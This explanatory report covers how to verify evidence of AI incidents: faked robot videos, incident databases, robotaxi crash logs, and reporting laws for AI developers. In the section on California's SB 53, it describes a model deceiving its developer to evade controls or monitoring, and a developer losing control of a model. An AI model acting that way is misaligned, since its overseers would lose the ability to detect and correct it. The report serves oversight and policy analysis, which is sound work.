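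Proving that AI made the Daejeon picture would strengthen the case that an AI incident occurred. Proving that AI made the robot video removes the only evidence that a robot escaped. An investigator therefore has to settle which claim is in dispute before running any test. A robot video could still become an incident of the first kind, for example if it led an ambulance crew to search for the robot. The record should then describe a deceptive video, not a malfunctioning robot. (This is an inference from the database's rules, not a case its editors have reported.)

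Genuine footage of a robot can also mislead viewers about what controlled it. In a clip that spread in early September, a humanoid robot in a Russian electronics shop appears to kick a man who has pushed it. Ameesha S (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, reports that some viewers thought the robot was defending itself, while others asked whether someone was controlling it remotely. Ubergizmo's *That Terminator Fight Looks Real, But Autonomy Is The Real Question* (2026) discusses a similar clip of a man facing a tall humanoid, which looks real but doesn't prove that the machine fought autonomously. If a person ordered the kick in the Russian shop by remote control, the kick was still real, but the AI may only have kept the robot upright.

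### How errors could get into the record

A small news site might take a runaway robot video at face value and report that a machine has escaped from a hospital. If other sites copy the story and someone submits one of the articles to a database, the editor might count the articles as separate sources, although they all rely on one clip. This scenario is an inference from how the collections work, and the robot videos aren't known to have entered either one.

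People could reject a true report because they assume the footage is fake. On 15 October 2026 a prototype Tesla Roadster drove upside down on a curved ramp in Texas, launched into the air, twisted using its thrusters and landed. Popular AI (2026), in *Is the viral Tesla Roadster flying video AI-generated?*, explains that the stunt was real, although suspicion was understandable. Tesla streamed it and invited spectators, and Elon Musk joked beforehand that the company needed an audience to prove it wasn't AI. By 21 October Lead Stories was debunking an AI-made video of a Roadster flying off a city rooftop, partly by comparing it with the genuine footage. Most accidents have no invited audience, so a lone witness who filmed a prototype crashing on an empty test road that week might have had trouble convincing anyone.

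Chatbots can make verification harder by misidentifying authentic video and images. The AI Incident Database includes reports that Grok called a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake in March 2026, and that Gemini and Grok misattributed an authentic photograph of a graveyard for victims of the Minab school strike to an unrelated disaster. An editor who used a chatbot to screen submissions could reject good evidence because of similar errors.

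### What the AI Incident Database accepts

Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not judge every factual claim. Each source is a "report", and the editors' short account of the event is an "incident". Ten articles about one collision should produce ten reports and one incident. The database's current rules date from 1 October 2026.

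Editors ask five questions before creating an incident record. The database accepted the Daejeon image, so its editors evidently thought it passed. The other answers below are inferred from the rules.

| Question | Runaway robot video | Daejeon wolf image |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | No, since no robot escaped | Yes, a search in April 2026 |
| Can the editor identify an AI system? | Only the video generator | An image generator, even if nobody knows which |
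| Did the system help to cause the harm? | There is no known harm to explain | Yes, if the image misdirected the search |
| Was there harm or credible near harm? | None reported | Yes, to a public search |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Not for an escape | Enough to say "reportedly" |

For the third question, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The system doesn't have to be the only cause. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It counts if a worker cuts the power to a thrashing robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and stops itself.

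Atherton and McGregor also rank the sources an editor can base a new record on. They prefer public documents that directly establish the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a recall report. Next come independent news reports with clear sourcing, then specialist or local sources with facts unavailable elsewhere. Firsthand social media posts come last, for when they are the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate them. They tell editors to avoid screenshots and reposts whose origin nobody can trace.

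This order is sensible, but it ranks sources by type, not accuracy. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that an institution may protect itself from blame in its own documents, and say that the strongest record often combines those documents with journalism.

If people dispute a video's authenticity, editors should attribute the finding in the title, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". A detector's output alone may not be enough to state as fact that a video is AI-generated, since detectors did badly on reposted crisis footage. Editors must also check that a source says AI made the material, not merely that someone suspected it or had altered the file digitally.

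The wording of a record changes with the evidence. Editors write "allegedly" while a lawsuit is pending or after a settlement without an admission, and state a court's finding plainly. If later reporting undermines a central claim, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors should pause or revise the record, and may remove it if nothing still supports the AI's involvement. A company's denial alone shouldn't trigger these steps, since companies could then erase records by denying them. Atherton and McGregor don't say this explicitly, but it follows from their demand for evidence.

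The case for recording allegations is that many injured people can't prove their claims, and a database limited to cases with a verdict would omit most of them. But totals drawn from the records count allegations and established facts alike. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy, an additional classification that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". At the time, this classification covered 188 of more than 750 incidents, so a researcher who wanted only the well-established causes would have had to ignore at least three quarters of the database.

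### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD's software starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out what follows:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events.
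2. The same models classify each article separately. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes theirs.
3. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles in highly ranked outlets.
4. The software looks for similar events already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether to merge them.

The OECD says it does not independently verify the accuracy of the news it collects. The second step checks whether the articles fit the definition of an incident, not whether they are true. Five articles based on one fake robot video could all describe a robot injuring pedestrians, and the models would be right to classify each as a report of an incident. More copies would strengthen that classification but add no evidence that the event happened. This is also an inference from the published method.

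Corrections may also fail to update the original entry. The software writes its summary when it adds the event, and collects further articles for only four days. According to the OECD, the software is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. A debunking published a week after the original story could therefore leave the first summary unchanged and perhaps create a second entry.

The monitor is fast and covers far more news than a few editors could read. It also labels its machine-written text as "AI generated". OECD entries include the software's reasons for the classification, so a reader can see where it went wrong. A human editor is more likely to notice that five articles share a source, but only if the editor opens them.

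### Why counts are not rates of harm

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, citing the AI Incident Database. Reports of incidents had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had exceeded the total for 2024. Harm may well have risen, but the increase in reports could also come from more people using AI, more reporters covering it, or editors working through a backlog.

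Between May and July 2026, the database added 148 incidents, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Its editor explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage and work backwards. The cluster reflects his search, so it doesn't show that Kosovo has an unusual amount of AI harm. Countries without such a search may have just as many unrecorded cases.

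The totals also depend heavily on how incidents are counted. The database's 148 additions come to about 1.6 a day. The OECD gives two figures for its monitor, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. Even the lower figure is about six times the database's rate, although the two collections use different definitions and some of the database's additions were old cases.

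A rate needs a denominator, such as miles driven or conversations held. Suppose one robotaxi company has 80 crashes in 40 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 1 million miles. The first has more crashes, but the second crashes five times as often per mile. Neither the database nor the monitor collects such denominators for every kind of AI system.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. These shares can also mislead, because a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. This could happen to privacy if reports about it doubled while those about deepfakes tripled. Both collections are much better for finding cases to study than for estimating how common a harm is.

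### A robotaxi hits a cyclist

Suppose a bystander posts a clip in which a robotaxi hits a cyclist at a junction. Investigators confirm that the clip is genuine and find the junction on a map. They can see the colour of the traffic lights and who entered the junction first. They can also estimate the car's speed. If its front bumper takes 30 frames to travel between two lamp posts 12 metres apart, and the phone recorded 30 frames a second, the car was travelling at 12 metres a second, or about 43 km/h. They need the original file to estimate the speed, because someone may have slowed the posted copy.

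The clip can't show whether the automated system was driving. A person in the driver's seat might have been steering or only supervising. An empty seat makes a human driver much less likely, but a remote operator may have been sending the car instructions. The clip also can't show whether the sensors detected the cyclist.

| Record | What it can help to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander's clip | Place, approximate speed, who moved first | Doesn't show what was controlling the car |
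| Police report | Positions, damage, injuries, names of witnesses | Officers usually arrive after the crash |
| Vehicle logs | Whether the system was on, what it detected, when it braked | The company holds them |
| Crash report to the regulator | The company's formal account | The regulator publishes it largely as submitted |

In the United States, the regulator's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2025) requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Companies must report a collision with a cyclist within five days of learning of it. They must report less serious crashes, such as those causing only property damage above $1,000, the following month. Failing to report fully or truthfully can cost up to $27,874 per violation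 per day.

Finding the crash in NHTSA's data doesn't prove that the software was driving at the moment of impact. The data includes crashes in which the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and "engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch it on. At 43 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in that time, and a human could have taken over on the way. The wide window is still useful, because a system could steer a car into danger and hand over control two seconds before the collision. A log entry of "manual" at impact would then be accurate but would omit the system's role, so investigators should ask for records of the whole sequence.

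The report may also have begun with the bystander's clip. A company has to report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which can come from a media report or a customer's complaint, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. NHTSA doesn't say so, but a convincing fake could therefore lead to an official filing, which an editor might then cite as confirmation of the video. To avoid this circularity, the editor should check what source the company gives and whether it had data from the car. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* list both among the details a company must update when it receives materially new information.

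NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets a company ask the agency to keep its narrative of a crash confidential. The public data give the month but not the day, and omit the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, so it may take some work to match a clip to a report. Companies must pass on new information they receive, but don't have to look for it.

Ordinary cars with driver assistance are harder to investigate than robotaxis. They may record less, and a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. Manufacturers whose cars transmit more data may therefore report more crashes even if their cars are no less safe. The AI Incident Database lists a fatal crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and the driver reportedly said that a driver-assistance mode was engaged. A driver in that position has an obvious reason to blame the car, and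 a video from the street would not show whether the mode was engaged. NHTSA's order covers only motor vehicles, so it would not require a report if a humanoid robot kicked a customer.

### When the company holds the best evidence

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis* (Gil, 2026) reports that the company told NHTSA about five vehicles in Phoenix that had driven past ramp closure signs, and about further incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Another driver could have filmed one of the cars passing a sign, but footage from outside the car could not have shown why it did so.

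Waymo's account is fairly strong evidence that the incidents happened, because a company has little reason to invent failures in its own product. It is weaker evidence that there were no others. By the same reasoning, a company's claim after a collision that its system was switched off deserves little weight until the company produces the log. These judgments are inferences, using the same test as for a politician's denial.

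Paeth and colleagues point out that developers and operators have privileged access to the facts, but that their logs may record too little, and someone may corrupt or destroy them. An investigator should therefore ask the company on the first day to preserve the data from at least the 30 seconds before the crash and to give a hash of the file to the police or an insurer. The data should include the software version and the raw sensor recordings, because an animated reconstruction contains only what its maker chose to show.

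The bystander's clip then becomes useful again, as a check on the log. If the log records a speed of 25 km/h but an estimate from the lamp posts in the clip is 43 km/h, at least one figure is wrong. A traffic camera, another car's dashcam or the cyclist's GPS watch may show which. If all these sources match the log on speed and timing, its record of whether the system was on is more believable, although somebody could have altered that entry alone.

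A reporter without access to the log can publish what the evidence supports, for example that a robotaxi hit a cyclist and that the company has not released data showing whether a person or the software was driving. An editor at the AI Incident Database could write "reportedly" and note who says the automated system was on. If the log later shows that a person was steering and the software played no part, the editor can reclassify or remove the record.

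## Proof that regulators and auditors of AI developers can rely on

A bystander can film a robotaxi crash on a public street, but when an AI model deceives the engineers who monitor it, the only traces may be on the developer's own computers. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what the developer tells them. New laws require developers to report serious incidents quickly, but the American ones require very little proof.

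### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: people are hurt because someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people are hurt because a developer loses control of a model, or a "catastrophic risk" comes true, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon that the model helped to create. The fourth requires no injury, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The evidence for the fourth kind would probably consist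 almost entirely of internal logs.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four kinds. The EU's main reporting rule, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

| Law | Deadline | What the first report must contain | Power in the law to inspect or demand records |
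|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | The same four items | None, but the regulator can add reporting requirements |
| Illinois Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, on the same test | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | None for the state, but an outside auditor sees records from 2028 |
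| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | May be incomplete, with a full report to follow | Yes |

All three states also require developers to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's and Illinois's deadlines allow less delay than California's, because a developer can't postpone the report until it has finished investigating.

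None of the three states requires a log, a recording or a test result with the report, so a developer could mislead them with a few false sentences, without forging any evidence. All three laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

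A state attorney general who sues can demand documents through the court, but first needs a reason to sue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, a leaked recording could start an investigation, and a false claim that the recording is fake could prevent one.

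Staffing may also limit what the states can check. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing reports might also help with verification, because a developer that told two states different things would risk being caught.

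### Stronger powers in Europe

Article 73 requires a company to investigate after an incident, and to tell the authorities before it alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The American laws lack this notice requirement, which serves the same purpose as keeping an untouched original of a video.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that incident reporting will start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

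The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) excludes general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A separate duty in Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of the riskiest of these models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 doesn't set a number of days.

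The July regulation gives the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, such as AI in regulated products. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep data and to give them access to the AI system. A company that refuses an inspection the office has ordered may face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

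Officials can enter only premises in the European Union, and many of the largest developers have their headquarters and data centres elsewhere. For those companies, the power to demand records and inspect remotely will matter more, but records supplied from a distance are easier to falsify than premises an inspector visits in person.

### What an Illinois auditor can see

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must describe any material departures from the rules, the developer's internal controls, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

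The company may restrict copying and note-taking and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep a copy may be unable to show later that the company has replaced a document. The auditor could solve this problem by recording a hash of each file, as long as the company kept the files. The Illinois law doesn't mention hashes, so auditors would have to negotiate the right to record them.

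The state receives a redacted audit report. The audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks and public disclosures, while incident reporting is in another section. An auditor would still examine how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the company's framework has to describe that. But the law doesn't clearly require anyone to search for incidents the company failed to report.

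### Claims that forged evidence could support

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an AI developer gave a regulator or auditor a synthetic image, video or document. The risks in this table are inferred from cases in other fields, such as the landlord's smoke detector in Leeds.

| Claim | Evidence that someone could fake | Stronger proof |
|---|---|---|
| The company guards its model weights well | Photographs of locked doors, entry records | An unannounced visit, and outside testers who try to break in |
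| A data centre is small or mostly idle | A satellite image or electricity bill from the company | Images bought from two satellite operators, meter readings from the utility |
| A model passed a safety test | A video or screenshots of the test | An evaluator who runs the test, and logs signed when written |
| A manager told staff to skip a test | A leaked recording or screenshot | The company's own records, and other people who were present |

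The limit on a landlord's photographs also applies to the first row of the table. A real picture of a locked server room doesn't show whether an engineer can copy the model's weights using a laptop at home. Testers would learn much more by trying to steal a harmless dummy file.

### Data centres seen from above

AI can produce convincing satellite images of places that don't exist. In *Deep fake geography?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a model to turn a map of Tacoma, Washington, into satellite images that resembled Seattle or Beijing. The Beijing version put tall buildings on Tacoma's streets. A similar tool could remove a row of cooling units from a picture of a data centre.

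A regulator can make this much harder by ordering the images directly, from at least two operators with their own satellites. Two resellers may be selling the same picture, which would count as one source. Pictures from different days and angles are best, because the shadows of the cooling units should change to match the sun's position. The Iran war showed that a government can persuade satellite companies to withhold images, so a regulator can't always rely on getting them.

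Satellite images can help regulators and auditors estimate how much computing a site could do. Suppose that power lines and cooling equipment suggest a capacity of 100 megawatts, and that each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (illustrative round figures). The site could run about 70,000 chips, which together would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three state laws, in about six weeks. This estimate would cast doubt on a company's claim that the site was too small to train such a model.

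The estimate doesn't show what the chips did. They may have been switched off, which the utility's meter readings could reveal. They may also have been used to answer customers' questions, which can look much like training from outside. SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers, but outsiders can't easily verify a count of training operations.

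*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what happened inside a data center. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it trained the model in the snapshot. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. These measures would give much stronger proof than a photograph of the building, but the chips would need built-in software that their owner can't tamper with, as a signing camera does.

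Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion. A regulator could use these to decide where to ask for an inspection, which needs the country's consent.

### Videos of tests and signed logs

A developer might publish a genuine video of its model refusing ten dangerous requests in a row, and the video could still mislead. If the model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, it has a 35% chance of refusing all ten. A developer that films four sessions has an 82% chance of getting at least one perfect video, and can leave out the others. It is better for an outside evaluator to choose the requests and run the test. The evaluator should also record a hash of the model's weights, to check later whether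 the developer released the same model.

When an evaluator can't be present, a signed log is the best substitute. The testing software writes an entry for each attempt and includes a hash of the previous entry. If someone later changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. To expose such a rewrite, the software signs the latest hash every hour and sends it to an outside party, such as the auditor, who can then detect any change to the earlier entries.

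The log can still be false from the start, because a company could run the test on a safer model or leave some attempts out. An auditor can reduce the risk of missing attempts by requiring the company to register each test before it starts, and then asking about any test without a result. The auditor can also compare the log with the cloud provider's bill. If the log accounts for 100 hours of computing and the bill for 400, the company should explain the other 300.

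### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading developers gave outsiders more direct access in late 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

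In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Such access removes much of the opportunity for forgery, since an evaluator who can question the model and the engineers doesn't need a video of a test. It helps less with events before the evaluators arrived, for which they still depend on the company's records. The comparison with bank examiners is also generous, because bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR has an agreement with the company it examines.

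The limits on publication matter most when the findings are bad. A report can safely omit a password, but omitting the details of a failed test could mislead readers. Evaluators should mark every redaction and say whether it hides anything that affects their conclusions. Delaying publication by a month might be reasonable while engineers fix a security flaw, but not if the company releases the model in the meantime.

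### When a company calls a leak fake

Suppose an employee records a meeting in which a manager tells staff to skip a required safety test, and the company says someone cloned the manager's voice. No AI developer is known to have dismissed a genuine recording this way, but politicians have, and a company that works on AI could make the claim sound especially plausible.

A false denial might itself break the law in California, New York and Illinois, which bar large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. This is an inference from the laws' wording, and a company could defend itself by showing that it made the denial reasonably and in good faith.

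SB 53 protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. SB 53 doesn't cover reports to journalists, so an employee who takes a recording to a newspaper may have to rely on other laws. Illinois offers similar protection, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

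The recording may create legal trouble, because California generally forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. An employee should speak to a lawyer first. Written notes of the meeting's date, who attended, and the titles and numbers of relevant documents are often enough. An authority with the power to demand records can then get the company's own copies, which the company can hardly dismiss as AI-generated. If a recording already exists, the employee should keep the original on the device and give the lawyer its hash the same day.

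An authority should be equally careful about accepting a leak. California, New York and Illinois let members of the public report incidents, so a prankster or a competitor could submit a fake screenshot of a chat between engineers. Before acting on it, an official should ask the sender for the original file and look for a second employee who saw the conversation. If the source could face retaliation, the official should make these checks before contacting the company, and then request a month of records, because asking for the one message might reveal who leaked it.
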